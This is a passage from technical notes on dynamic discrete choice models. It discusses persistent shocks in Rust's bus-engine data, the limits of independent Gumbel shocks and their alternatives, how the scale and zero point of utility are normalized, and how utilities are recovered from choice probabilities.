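The data provide little evidence about persistent costs because the 37 buses had only 33 engine replacements in total. Norets's model also resets the persistent shock with each new engine, so the timing of one replacement cannot help predict the next. The researcher has to infer persistence mainly from how replacement varies with mileage, the same evidence used to estimate the running cost.

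Shephard's results for all four bus groups provide weak evidence that shocks persist. Allowing for persistence raises the log-likelihood by only 0.4, when significance at the 5 per cent level would need a gain of about 2. The persistence estimate of 0.925, with a standard error of 0.127, makes the evidence look much stronger, but I trust the likelihood comparison more because the estimate is close to its upper limit of 1, where standard errors are unreliable.

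The assumed discount factor also matters. When Shephard assumes that Zurcher is myopic, allowing for persistence raises the log-likelihood by 3.1 and the estimated running cost by 44 per cent. Selection implies that the cost estimate should rise, since ignoring persistence understates the cost of mileage.

Blevins's evidence is much stronger, but it concerns how the company used its buses. In his model, the hidden state makes some buses cover fewer miles than others month after month, and half of such a difference would take about four years to fade. The hidden state has no detectable effect on costs. A likelihood-ratio test strongly rejects the model without it (the statistic is 87.4, against a critical value of 7.8). His 4,329 monthly observations of mileage let him estimate the persistence precisely. Conditional independence therefore seems to fail for these buses, but correcting the failure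 changes the two cost estimates by only 3 and 5 per cent, well within their margins of error.

### Checks to run before adding hidden states

If conditional independence holds, earlier choices should not help predict the current choice given the current state x. A researcher can test this by regressing current choices on a flexible function of x and last period's choice. The function has to be flexible because a poorly chosen one can make past choices look informative when they are not.

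If x already includes last period's choice, as it does in a model with switching costs, the researcher can add the choice from the period before. In the example with options A and B, 81 per cent of people who chose A in both of the last two periods choose it again, compared with 61 per cent of those who chose B and then A. A switching cost that depends only on the last choice cannot produce this gap. The gap could still come from a missing observed variable or from a habit that takes several periods to form, so the test shows that something is missing but not what it is.

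The bus data need a different version of the test, because every earlier choice in an engine's life was to keep it. One could test whether the number of months an engine took to reach its current mileage helps predict replacement, or whether buses that needed their first replacement early also need their second early. The second test would detect lasting differences between buses, but not faults that disappear with the old engine.

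No choice model is needed to test whether shocks predict the next state. If they do not, the miles a bus was driven last month should not help predict the miles it is driven this month, given its current mileage and the decision to keep the engine. Blevins's results imply that the 1975 GMC buses would fail this test.

A temporary incentive gives the best evidence on whether past choices have a real effect. Suppose a subsidy leads everyone to choose A for one period and then ends. If hidden traits explain all the persistence, 70 per cent will choose A in the next period, the same share as before the subsidy. The logit with a switching cost predicts 76 per cent. The comparison is valid only if the subsidy affects later payoffs solely through the choice of A and people did not change their earlier choices because they expected it.

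## What is excluded when shocks are independent and Gumbel across actions

Shocks that add to utility and last only one period can still be related across actions within that period. For example, a bad back makes every manual job less attractive at once. The dynamic logit rules this out because it draws the shock to each action independently, so a bad shock to one manual job doesn't make a bad shock to another more likely.

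### Substitution between actions

Divide the softmax probability of one action by that of another. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

P(a|x) / P(b|x) = exp( [ v(x,a) − v(x,b) ]/σ )

The odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the values of those two actions. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It implies that if one action is removed, the people who would have taken it switch to the others in proportion to how popular those already were.

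Suppose 25 per cent of workers choose office job A, 25 per cent choose office job B and 50 per cent choose a manual job. If job A closes, the logit predicts that a third of job A's workers will move to job B and two-thirds to the manual job. Most people would expect the majority to move to job B, since someone who chose one office job probably likes office work.

In a dynamic model, IIA holds only for given values v, which include the value of future choices. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, use the example of a student who chooses between college and work. Suppose both paths are equally pleasant now and each leads to one equally good job, so the student picks college with probability 0.5. A second job of the same quality then opens to graduates. With σ = 1 and β = 0.95, the value of college rises by 0.95 × log 2, or 0.66, and its probability rises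 to 0.66. The odds between college and work change even though the current payoff of each stays the same.

When a third action appears, the dynamic logit requires the odds between the other two to stay fixed only if the new action leaves their values unchanged, as a one-day offer would. A researcher therefore can't reject the model just because the odds changed.

The increase from 50 to 66 per cent is reasonable if the second job differs from the first, but the model predicts the same increase even if the second job is the first one advertised again.

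### Duplicate actions

Suppose Zurcher keeps an engine with probability 0.8 and replaces it with probability 0.2. For this month only, a second workshop offers identical rebuilt engines at the same price, and the researcher lists it as a separate action. Under IIA, the odds of keeping the engine versus using the first workshop stay at 4 to 1. The three probabilities become 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so the chance of a replacement rises from 20 to 33 per cent when it should stay at 20.

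Duplicates also raise the log-sum value. If the researcher lists every action in a state n times, the sum inside the logarithm is multiplied by n, so the state's value rises by σ log n. If the researcher lists only one action n times, the value rises by σ log(1 + (n − 1)p), where p is that action's choice probability before duplication.

If the duplicate is permanent, the chooser receives this bonus every period. With σ = 1, β = 0.95 and a single action that appears twice, the discounted total is log 2/(1 − 0.95), or 13.9 units. By comparison, an advantage of one unit is enough to turn an even choice into a 73 per cent one. Suppose a school leaver chooses between two careers that are identical except that, from next year on, the model lists the only job in one of them twice. The model then gives odds of about 524,000 to 1 in favour of that career.

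A bonus that is the same in every state doesn't affect choices, because it adds the same constant to all future values. It matters when the list of actions is longer in some states than in others. In a retirement model, for instance, a retired person usually has one action and a working person has several. If the researcher divides work into ten levels of hours instead of five, staying in the labour force becomes more valuable in the model. The estimated utility of work must then be lower to match the same retirement rate.

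Often there is no natural way to count actions. Ackerberg and Rysman (2002), in *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete Choice Models*, point out that a researcher can treat the BMW 3 Series as one car or as several, distinguished by engine and body type. A simple check is to split or merge a few actions, re-estimate the model and see whether the predictions change.

### The expected shock of a chosen action

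The bonus arises because the model counts the shock as a real payoff. The total payoff from the best action, v(x,a) + ε(a), has average W(x). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with Gumbel shocks this average is the same whichever action turns out to be best. So

v(x,a) + E[ ε(a) | a chosen ] = W(x)

Under the softmax rule, W(x) − v(x,a) equals −σ log P(a|x), so the average shock to a chosen action is also this amount. For an action taken once in a thousand times, the average shock is 6.9σ.

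The equation has the odd implication that, in any given state, people who make a very unusual choice are on average exactly as well off as people who make the usual one. In the model, Zurcher replaces a nearly new engine because something made replacement unusually attractive that month. If replacement has a probability of one in a thousand, then when it occurs the average shock to replacing is 6.9σ and the average shock to keeping is only −1.0σ. But if he replaced the engine because it broke down, the large shock should be a negative one to keeping.

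Data on choices cannot settle this. With two actions, mirror-image Gumbel shocks, which have the long tail on the left, give the same choice probabilities and the same W(x) as the standard model. This is because mean-zero shocks affect both only through their difference, which has the same distribution in either case. But in the months when Zurcher replaces the engine, the mirror-image shocks average 1.0σ for replacing and −6.9σ for keeping, and his average payoff is 5.9σ lower than in the standard model. Estimates of how well off people are when they take a particular rare action therefore come from the assumed distribution.

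Averaged over all actions, the chosen action's shock adds −σ Σ P(a|x) log P(a|x) to expected utility, which is σ times the entropy of the choice probabilities. With two actions, this is 0.10σ when one has a 98 per cent chance of being chosen and 0.69σ when both are equally likely. Rawat and Rust note that the same term appears in reward learning as a direct preference for randomizing. If the shocks are mistakes, the chooser gets none of this utility, and W(x) overstates welfare.

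### The value of a longer list

A new option brings a new shock for every person, and some of those shocks are large. Ackerberg and Rysman argue that this makes researchers overestimate the benefit of new products. They compare the logit with a model in which products are spaced evenly along a line of length 1. The average distance between two products is 1 when there are two and 1/2 when there are five, because the added products lie between the first two. In the logit, a new product is always as different from the existing ones as they are from each other.

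Assuming independent Gumbel shocks can have a large effect on welfare estimates. *Discrete Choice Models as Structural Models of Demand* (Bajari and Benkard, 2003) cites Amil Petrin's study of the minivan. In his logit estimates, the average buyer gained $7,414 from the existence of a vehicle that sold for $8,722, and 10 per cent of consumers would have paid over $20,000 for the option to buy one. When the model let tastes vary between people, several per cent would still have paid that much. The paper also reports that, in Ackerberg and Rysman's study of telephone directories, the estimated best number of directories fell from more than 10 to 5 when a more flexible model replaced the logit.

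The Gumbel distribution's long right tail is part of the problem. The table compares the Gumbel and normal distributions when all actions are equally good and the shocks are independent. All figures are in standard deviations of a single shock.

| Number of actions | Average best shock, Gumbel | Average best shock, normal | Average loss if the favourite disappears, Gumbel | Average loss if the favourite disappears, normal |
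|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 3.59 | 2.51 | 0.78 | 0.36 |

With two actions, removing the agent's favourite causes nearly the same average loss of utility under Gumbel shocks as under normal shocks. With 100 actions, the loss is more than twice as large under Gumbel shocks, and it never falls below σ (0.78 standard deviations) however many substitutes there are. Bajari and Benkard prove that, as a result, competing firms in a model with Gumbel shocks can charge well above cost even when the number of otherwise identical products is unlimited. With independent normal shocks, the markup shrinks to zero as the number of products grows.

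Normal shocks do not remove the problem entirely, since the largest shock still grows without limit as options are added. Bajari and Benkard show that in both models the shock eventually accounts for nearly all the utility of the chosen option. These results concern one-off purchases, but a dynamic model adds up the gains over every future period, so the error can become much larger.

### When to decide and which options to keep

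The dynamic logit gives every action its own shock, even when two actions have the same immediate payoff and differ only in what they make possible later. In *Dynamic Random Utility*, Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) compare this with a model in which shocks affect only the utility of current consumption, so two actions with the same current consumption get the same shock and the chooser compares them only by their future value. They prove three results about independent shocks to actions, none of which depends on the Gumbel formula.

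Suppose a person chooses today between having only option z tomorrow and having both z and y. Keeping both costs nothing, so someone with shocks to consumption alone never picks the smaller set, except in a tie. Independent Gumbel shocks to actions rule out this behaviour, because the probability of picking the smaller set is then always above zero and below one half. If y is worth 2 units more than z and β = 0.95, that probability in the dynamic logit is 12 per cent when the shock scale σ is 1 and 22 per cent when it is 2. The person gives up flexibility more often when shocks are larger, even though larger shocks make flexibility more valuable.

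The second result is about the timing of decisions. A student with offers from two PhD programmes will visit both in any case. She can commit before or after the visits, and there is no penalty for waiting. She waits if the only shocks are to consumption, but with independent shocks to actions she is more likely than not to commit early. This is because choosing the action with the better shock brings a positive expected payoff, which discounting makes worth more if it comes sooner.

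The dynamic logit usually predicts a slight preference for deciding early. If the programmes are equally good on average, β = 0.95 and the delay is one period, the probability of deciding early is 50.8 per cent. If the choice is between deciding next year and deciding in ten years, the probability of deciding next year is 56 per cent. The more serious error is the prediction that about half of all students give up useful information and get nothing in return, when the other model predicts that none would.

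This result still holds when the shocks are correlated across actions, unless the correlation is perfect. It also holds when people differ permanently, since each type still prefers to decide early.

The third result concerns the estimated discount factor. A person can take option a now, or wait and choose between a and b next period. If waiting involves no consumption, the consumption model has a shock only to the payoff from taking a now. The dynamic choice model also adds a shock to waiting. This extra noise pushes the predicted probabilities towards one half, so the researcher needs a more extreme discount factor to fit the same data.

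For example, suppose a is worth 2 on average and b is worth 4, the researcher knows these values, and the shocks are standard normal. If the person's discount factor is 0.7 and shocks affect only consumption, she waits 80 per cent of the time. A researcher who adds a shock to waiting would estimate a discount factor of 0.79. If her true discount factor were 0.3, the estimate would be 0.22. The error exaggerates how patient or impatient people are.

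According to Frick and colleagues, shocks to actions make estimation easier because they give every action a positive probability, but they also make people give up options they could keep at no loss. In some stopping problems, including the one above, shocks to consumption alone give every choice a positive probability, so a researcher doesn't need shocks to actions. Frick and colleagues cite Ariel Pakes's 1986 study of patent renewal as an application of this approach. For other problems, they mention the possibility of combining the two kinds of shock and estimating the weight on each.

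Fudenberg and Strzalecki defend shocks to actions with the example of someone who buys tins of tuna to eat later and so consumes nothing at the time of purchase. If shocks are independent over time and affect only consumption, the model implausibly predicts that people in the same observed state all buy the same number of tins. People might gradually learn about their future tastes, but a model of that learning would be much harder to solve.

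Shocks to actions make decisions about the distant future look noisy. Suppose one reward is worth 2 units more than another and σ = 1. The dynamic logit predicts that people choose the better reward 88 per cent of the time if it arrives immediately. With β = 0.95, the figure falls to 67 per cent if the reward arrives 20 periods after the choice, and to 54 per cent if it arrives 50 periods after. This happens because discounting shrinks the difference between the rewards while the shocks to today's choice stay the same size. The prediction may describe careless choices about the distant future reasonably well, but it seems a poor description of someone choosing a pension plan with care.

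### Alternatives and their computing costs

The usual first step away from the logit is to let similar actions have correlated shocks.

| Model | What it frees | What it still restricts | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested logit | Correlation within groups of actions | IIA within each group; the researcher chooses the groups | Formulas remain; at least one extra parameter |
| Other generalized extreme value models | Overlapping groups and several levels of grouping | Each shock is still Gumbel | Formulas remain, but with more parameters |
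| Correlated normal shocks | Any pattern of correlation, and unequal spreads | Each shock is normal | An integral for every state, usually simulated |

In a nested logit, the researcher divides the actions into groups, called nests. A parameter τ between 0 and 1 measures how different the actions within a nest are. The value of nest g is

I(x,g) = τσ log Σ exp( v(x,a)/(τσ) )

where the sum runs over the actions in the nest. The value of the state is then σ log Σ exp( I(x,g)/σ ), where the sum runs over nests. The chance of choosing a nest follows the softmax rule with I in place of v, and the choice within the nest follows the softmax rule with scale τσ. At τ = 1 this is the ordinary logit.

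Listing an action n times in its own nest adds τσ log n to the value of that nest, and this amount approaches zero as τ does. In the example with two identical workshops, τ = 0.2 gives a replacement probability of 22 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in the logit and the correct 20 per cent. The permanent duplicate job is worth 2.8 units, compared with 13.9 in the logit.

Nested logit belongs to the family of generalized extreme value models, which all have a closed formula for the value of a state. Choice probabilities are again the derivatives of that formula, and solving the dynamic problem takes little more work than with independent Gumbel shocks. However, the shocks still have a long right tail, so the loss from removing a favourite alternative still does not shrink to zero as the number of independent alternatives grows.

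Researchers who use a nested logit can also misjudge how similar the actions in a nest are. Ackerberg and Rysman imagine a town where one fast-food chain has half the market. A second chain enters, prices stay the same, and each chain ends up with a quarter. Because the second chain took customers only from the first, the estimated nested logit implies that the two are perfect substitutes and that a tiny price cut would win every fast-food customer, even though prices never changed in the data. But the second chain may have taken over half of the first chain's outlets. If customers care about distance, a price cut would attract only some of them.

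With correlated normal shocks, the researcher does not have to choose nests. Once the units are fixed, the covariances have nine free parameters with five actions and 44 with ten, and the data are rarely rich enough to estimate so many precisely. The researcher also has to integrate over one dimension fewer than the number of actions. Suppose a model has 90 states, takes 500 passes through the Bellman equation to solve and needs 200 trials of the parameters. The computer then evaluates the log-sum formula 9 million times. If it instead averages over 1,000 simulated draws, it has to find the best action 9 billion times. Simple simulation is also unreliable for rare actions, because an action with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37 per cent chance of never being best in 1,000 draws.

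Fudenberg and Strzalecki propose a simpler correction that keeps the same shocks. They subtract κσ log n from the value of a state with n actions, where κ measures how much the chooser dislikes having many actions to choose from. At κ = 0 the model is the dynamic logit. At κ = 1, a second equally good action adds no value, and if κ is 1 or more the chooser prefers to decide late. κ does not affect one-off choices, so a researcher can estimate it only from decisions that affect later options. For instance, ignoring price, someone who would skip 30 per cent of a magazine's issues is more likely than not to subscribe if κ is above 0.51.

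Ackerberg and Rysman's correction also depends on the number of products, but it changes current choices too. One version lowers the utility of each product as the number of products grows, as would happen if more brands had to share the same shops. Another reduces the spread of the shocks. Both versions share a weakness with κ, because they depend on how many options there are but not on what those options are. At κ = 1, a different job of equal quality adds as little value as a duplicate.

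### The case for independent Gumbel shocks

The Gumbel assumption is easiest to defend in models where its faults have no effect. With two actions, as in the bus model, IIA imposes no restriction because there is no third action. Correlation between the two shocks changes only the spread of their difference, which the scale σ already covers, so nested logit would add nothing. The shape of that difference's distribution can still affect the inferred utilities. If every state has the same number of equally distinct actions, the bonus for having more actions to choose from is much less likely to distort choices.

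With more actions, IIA applies to people of the same type in the same observed state, which is much weaker than IIA for a whole population. In the example with two office jobs and a manual job, suppose there are two equally large groups of workers. The first group chooses the three jobs with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the second with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. Together they produce the earlier shares of 25, 25 and 50 per cent. But if office job A closes and each group follows its own logit, 74 per cent of A's workers move to the other office job, compared with 33 per cent in a single logit. The model can therefore predict realistic substitution while keeping its formulas. It still gives a bonus to duplicates, because each person still receives a separate shock for every listed action.

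The more computing time researchers use on the shocks, the less they have for adding observed states or types of people. When the goal is to predict choices from a fixed list, those additions will often improve the model more than correlated shocks would. Bajari and Benkard criticize these shocks, but they also found that a model with no random shocks, in which people know every product perfectly, made demand implausibly sensitive to price. They suggest that the shocks may partly represent imperfect information, in which case researchers should not count them in full as welfare.

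This defence is much weaker when a policy adds options in some states, when the question is how much people gain from new options, or when people choose how early to commit. In those cases the answer can depend heavily on the bonus for each extra shock. If it does, the researcher could re-estimate the model with κ = 0 and κ = 1, which takes almost no extra programming, and then try a nested logit that groups the most similar actions.

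## Fixing the scale and the zero point of utility

Utility has no natural unit or zero, so a researcher has to choose both before estimating a model. The unit can be chosen arbitrarily. Researchers usually set the zero by giving one action a utility of zero in every state. In a dynamic model, that is an assumption about what people want, and some predictions depend on it.

### Why choices cannot reveal the unit

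In a dynamic logit, the expected value of the best action satisfies

W(x) = σ log Σ exp( [ u(x,a) + β Σ p(x'|x,a) W(x') ]/σ )

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. Multiply every utility and σ by the same positive number k, and try kW as the new solution. Inside the exponential, k cancels. The right side is then k times what it was, which is kW(x), so the guess is correct, and the equation has no other solution. Every choice-specific value v is also k times as large. The ratio v/σ therefore stays the same, and so does every choice probability.

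Choice data can therefore identify only u/σ. Most researchers set σ = 1 and report utilities as multiples of σ. The replacement cost of about 10 in the bus studies is thus about ten times the scale of the shocks, and choice data alone don't give that scale in dollars. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses the same convention for reward learning, where σ is called the temperature.

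Norets and Shimizu (2023), in *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, instead set the scale by fixing one utility coefficient at a chosen value and estimating the spread of the shocks from the data. This also places no restriction on the model, provided the chosen value has the correct sign.

Rescaling utilities leaves behaviour unchanged only if σ is rescaled by the same factor. Doubling every utility at a fixed σ has the same effect on behaviour as halving σ, so it makes choices less random.

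### Converting estimates between models and into money

Logit and probit models, which use Gumbel and normal shocks respectively, measure utility in different units.

| Convention | Variance of one shock | Variance of the difference between two independent shocks | Multiply estimates by this to get logit units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with σ = 1 | π²/6, or 1.64 | π²/3, or 3.29 | 1 |
| Probit where each shock has variance 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.28 |
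| Standard probit with two actions | 1/2 | 1 | 1.81 |

For any other σ, the logit variances are σ² times as large. The factors in the last column equate standard deviations, but they are only approximate because the two distributions have different shapes. Equating the slopes of the choice probabilities in the standard two-action probit and the logit, at the point where both actions are equally likely, gives a factor of 1.60 instead of 1.81.

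If the researcher knows one payoff in money, σ can be expressed in money too. Suppose a logit with σ = 1 gives an estimated replacement cost of 10, and the workshop charges $8,000 for a replacement. Then σ is $800, and an estimated running cost of 0.5 is $400.

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) uses data on crop returns to estimate σ, the scale of the shocks, in dollars for American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant. The estimate is $734 per acre, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from $358 to $1,110, so a single shock has a standard deviation of about $940 per acre. Someone who knows farming can judge whether unobserved influences on one year's decision are that large, which is hard to do when σ is set to 1.

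Changes in the log-sum value convert in the same way: the researcher divides them by the utility of one dollar.

### Two groups with the same utilities

Suppose two groups of workers have identical utilities. An extra $100 a week adds 1 to the utility of a job, and an extra hour of commuting a day subtracts 2. The scale σ is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. A researcher who doesn't know this sets σ = 1 for both and estimates a separate myopic logit for each.

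| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on pay, per $100 a week | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coefficient on commuting, per hour a day | −2 | −1 |
| Weekly pay that makes up for an extra hour | $200 | $200 |
| Probability of choosing a job that pays $100 more and is otherwise the same | 73% | 62% |
| σ in money, per week | $100 | $200 |

Apart from sampling error, the second group's coefficients are half the first's. The same would happen in a dynamic model if the groups had the same discount factor and faced the same transitions. Both groups would accept another hour of commuting for $200 a week, so the difference in coefficients doesn't mean that the second group minds commuting less.

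We cannot tell from choices whether the second group is noisier or cares half as much about everything, because halving all the utilities has the same effect as doubling σ. The two descriptions are equivalent in money terms, since both imply that unobserved influences are worth twice as much to the second group.

Ratios of coefficients, willingness to pay, predicted probabilities and σ in money are therefore safe to compare between groups, but raw coefficients and log-sum values in units of utility are not. Adding up the two groups' utilities to judge a policy would give the second group half the weight it should have. Converting to money first avoids this, but it counts a dollar as equally valuable to everyone.

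To check whether two groups differ only in noise, the researcher can estimate them together with shared coefficients, fixing σ = 1 for the first group and leaving σ free for the second. If this model fits about as well as one with separate coefficients for each group, a difference in scale is enough to explain the data. The check needs at least two coefficients, because two values of a single coefficient always differ by some factor.

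Pooling the groups despite this difference creates another problem. If the groups are equally large, 68 per cent of all workers choose a job that pays $100 more and 93 per cent choose one that pays $400 more. The pay gap quadruples, but the log-odds rise only from 0.74 to 2.61. In a pooled logit, each extra dollar therefore appears to matter less than the one before, even though utility is linear in pay for everyone.

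Scale can also differ from person to person. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* lets a person's coefficients rise or fall together as well as vary separately, and compares this with simpler models on ten data sets. Such models still need a convention for the scale. *Scale heterogeneity and its implications for discrete choice analysis* (Davis, Kragt and Burton, 2020) uses data from two choice experiments to show that the reported coefficients change with the arbitrary choice of convention.

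### Utilities that fit the same behaviour

In a one-off choice, adding the same number to the utility of every action doesn't affect behaviour, so setting one action's utility to zero only fixes the point from which the others are measured. In a dynamic model, adding the same number to every action's utility in only some states can change behaviour, because actions affect which states come next. If every action became 5 units better at high mileage, Zurcher would have a new reason to let his engines reach high mileage.

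Behaviour stays the same only if something offsets this incentive. Take any function h of the state and define

u_h(x,a) = u(x,a) + β E[ h(x') | x,a ] − h(x)

In each state x, the added terms subtract h(x) from utility and add the expected discounted value of h in the next state. Over the whole future, these additions and subtractions cancel on average, except for the first subtraction, which no decision can affect.

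The Bellman equation confirms this. Suppose the expected value of the best action is now W − h. The new value of action a is

u(x,a) + β E[ h(x') | x,a ] − h(x) + β E[ W(x') − h(x') | x,a ] = v(x,a) − h(x)

The value of every action in state x falls by the same amount, h(x), so choices do not change. The expected value of the best action also falls by h(x), to W(x) − h(x), as supposed. The argument works for any shock distribution with finite means.

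Conversely, for a given σ, discount factor and set of transitions, every utility function that produces the same behaviour has this form, as van der Laan and colleagues note for the softmax model. The data therefore leave one number per state undetermined. With 90 mileage intervals and two actions, there are 180 utilities to learn but only 90 independent choice probabilities.

A perfect fit proves little, as the case h = W shows. In that case, u_h(x,a) = v(x,a) − W(x) = σ log P(a|x). As Rawat and Rust point out, this utility function always fits perfectly, although it only restates how often people take each action.

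Van der Laan and colleagues show that a researcher can still use σ log P(a|x) to calculate how much better one decision rule is than another, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. This works because h changes the expected total utility of every rule by the same amount, so the difference between two rules does not depend on h.

Setting the utility of a reference action to zero in every state makes h equal to the total discounted utility of taking that action forever. If the action's true utility is zero in every state, h is zero and the estimates are correct. Otherwise, the estimated utilities of the other actions also reflect the reference action's payoffs.

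### A firm that enters and leaves a market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulate a firm that decides each period whether to be active. Entering costs 9 and leaving brings a scrap value of 10. A firm that stays active earns a variable profit, which depends on demand, and pays a fixed cost of 5.5. The discount factor is 0.95 and σ is 1.

Even if the researcher knows the variable profits and knows that the entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value do not depend on demand, they cannot separate those three amounts. Let h equal H for a firm that was active last period and zero for one that was not. This adds 0.95H to the payoff from entering, and subtracts H from the payoff from leaving and 0.05H from the payoff from staying. Researchers usually set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero, which here means H = 10 or H = −110.

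| Payoff | True | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entering | −9 | 0.5 | −113.5 |
| Staying active, medium demand | 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Leaving | 10 | 0 | 120 |

All three sets of payoffs produce the same behaviour. For example, a firm that enters and leaves one period later gets a discounted total of −9 + 0.95 × 10 = 0.5, and the total is the same in the other two columns. This total can be inferred from the firm's choices, but how it divides between entry and exit cannot.

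Suppose the government subsidizes entry, either by paying 0.9 or by covering 10 per cent of the entry cost. The true cost is 9, so these are the same policy. The table shows the predictions when demand is medium.

| Prediction | Before the subsidy | True effect of either subsidy | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 0.9: probability of entering | 87% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
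| Subsidy of 0.9: probability of staying | 81% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Subsidy of 10%: probability of entering | 87% | 90% | 87% | 99.8% |
| Subsidy of 10%: probability of staying | 81% | 70% | 81% | 0.4% |
| Subsidy of 10%: gain in value for a firm outside the market | – | 5.4 | −0.3 | 88.8 |

All the models predict the effect of the fixed payment correctly. Errors arise for the percentage subsidy because its size depends on the level of the entry cost. With the scrap value set to zero, entry seems to bring a gain of 0.5, so a 10 per cent subsidy shrinks that gain and acts as a small tax. With the fixed cost set to zero, the subsidy seems to be worth 11.35, and the model predicts that the firm will enter and leave repeatedly to collect it.

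### Which predictions depend on the reference action

By the same reasoning, a prediction of behaviour under another change is safe if the terms containing h still have the form that does not affect choices.

| Change | Does predicted behaviour depend on h? | Does the predicted change in value depend on h? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a known amount to an action's utility | No | No |
| Removing an action, with the same states and transitions | No | No |
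| Multiplying all utilities by the same number | No | Yes |
| Multiplying only one action's utility | Yes | Yes |
| Giving one group another group's utility for one action | Yes | Yes |
| Changing how the state evolves | Usually | Usually |

When a change multiplies all utilities by a number λ, h can affect the estimated welfare gain even though it does not affect choices. The terms in h become λ times as large, which is the same as replacing h with λh, so choices do not depend on h. But value is W − h before the change and the new W minus λh afterwards, so the estimated gain is wrong by (1 − λ)h(x).

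When transition probabilities change, different sets of payoffs that fit the data equally well usually stop giving the same predictions. The researcher calculated the adjustment to current payoffs from the old probabilities, so it no longer offsets the adjustment the chooser expects later under the new ones. The predictions therefore differ unless the change affects only variables that h does not depend on. In the entry example, h depends only on whether the firm was active, so all three sets of payoffs give the same predictions when Kalouptsidi and colleagues make the three levels of demand equally likely in every period.

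For the buses, the predicted effect of a $500 rise in the replacement cost does not depend on the choice of zero point, but the predicted effect of a 10 per cent rise does if the cost could vary with mileage. Rust avoids this problem by assuming that the replacement cost is the same at every mileage and setting the running cost of a new engine to zero. Even for the $500 rise, the researcher needs σ in dollars to convert the amount into the model's units.

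In the farmland study, Kalouptsidi and colleagues revisited a model by Paul Scott that set the cost of leaving land unplanted to zero, however long the land had been out of crops. They replaced this assumption with resale prices, which they treat as a measure of the land's value to its owner, and the prices led them to reject Scott's assumption. Both versions give a long-run elasticity of cropland with respect to crop returns of 0.57, because the data determine how much a 10 per cent rise in returns adds to utility.

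Their second counterfactual is similar to a fertilizer tax. It raises the cost of planting crops two years in a row by a tenth of what an owner saves by leaving the land fallow for a year. With Scott's assumption, planting costs $722 per acre after a year of crops and $2,584 after a fallow year, so the saving is negative and the policy becomes a subsidy. The model predicts 32 per cent more cropland. With resale prices, the two costs are $1,229 and $1,119, and cropland falls by 16 per cent. The second result is more plausible, but the confidence intervals for these costs are wide, and the result depends on land prices matching what the land is worth to owners.

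### Alternatives to a zero-utility action

Van der Laan and colleagues generalize the reference action. They require a weighted average of the utilities in each state to equal a known number:

Σ ν(a|x) u(x,a) = g(x)

Here the weights ν(a|x) add up to 1, and the researcher supplies both ν and g. Putting all the weight on one action and setting g to zero gives the usual assumption. Equal weights with g = 0 make the utilities in each state sum to zero. This treats the actions evenly but is no safer, because in the entry example the payoffs from entering and staying out average −4.5, not zero.

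This condition is more promising when extra data are available. Suppose that for some period people chose actions with known probabilities ν, as in an experiment, and someone recorded the payoffs. The average recorded payoff in state x then gives g(x), so the researcher does not have to guess it. Knowing the long-run value of following ν would also work.

Sometimes an exit option provides a natural zero. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. A reader who stops gets a payoff of zero and never returns, which fixes the utility of reading on. Setting the payoff from stopping to zero is more credible than doing so for an arbitrary action, but it assumes that stopping at a cliffhanger is no worse than stopping at the end of a story.

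Observing the same people in a second environment can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different transitions determine the utilities up to a constant. For example, if a bus moves to a route where it covers more miles, most choices of h that fitted the old behaviour will not fit the new behaviour. The method requires the costs at each mileage to be the same on both routes.

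Without such data, the researcher can report a range. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues derive the tightest possible bounds on utilities, behaviour and welfare under whatever restrictions the researcher is willing to defend. In the entry example, the firm's choices imply that the entry cost is 0.95 times the scrap value, minus 0.5. If the scrap value is between 5 and 15, the entry cost is between 4.25 and 13.75, and a 10 per cent subsidy is worth between 0.425 and 1.375. The researcher can solve the model for subsidies across that range and report the lowest and highest predictions.

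## How the assumed shock distribution determines the inferred utilities

After fixing the unit and zero point of utility, a researcher must still choose the shape of the shock distribution. Let F be the joint distribution of the shocks to all actions in one period, with mean zero. In the dynamic logit, the shocks are independent and Gumbel-distributed, but a researcher can recover utilities from choice probabilities under almost any F, and the utilities recovered depend on the F chosen.

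### From choice probabilities to utilities

Suppose the researcher has enough data to know the choice probabilities P(a|x) and the transition probabilities p(x'|x,a) exactly, and fixes the discount factor β and the utility of a reference action r in every state. The calculation starts with the differences between choice-specific values. With two actions, the chooser takes a rather than r when v(x,a) − v(x,r) is greater than ε(r) − ε(a), so

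v(x,a) − v(x,r) = Q( P(a|x) )

where Q is the quantile function of ε(r) − ε(a). For example, Q(0.9) is the number that this difference in shocks stays below 90 per cent of the time. F enters here because it determines Q. With Gumbel shocks, Q gives σ times the log-odds.

The same reversal works with any number of actions. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, proved that two different sets of value differences never produce the same choice probabilities. Norets and Takahashi (2013), in *On the surjectivity of the mapping between utilities and choice probabilities*, went further and proved that if F has a density, some set of value differences produces any choice probabilities that are all positive. A researcher who replaces Gumbel shocks with normal ones can therefore still match any positive choice probabilities.

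Each choice probability corresponds to a unique value difference only if the distribution of shock differences has no gaps. If the difference between two shocks never fell between 1 and 2, every value difference in that range would give the same choice probability.

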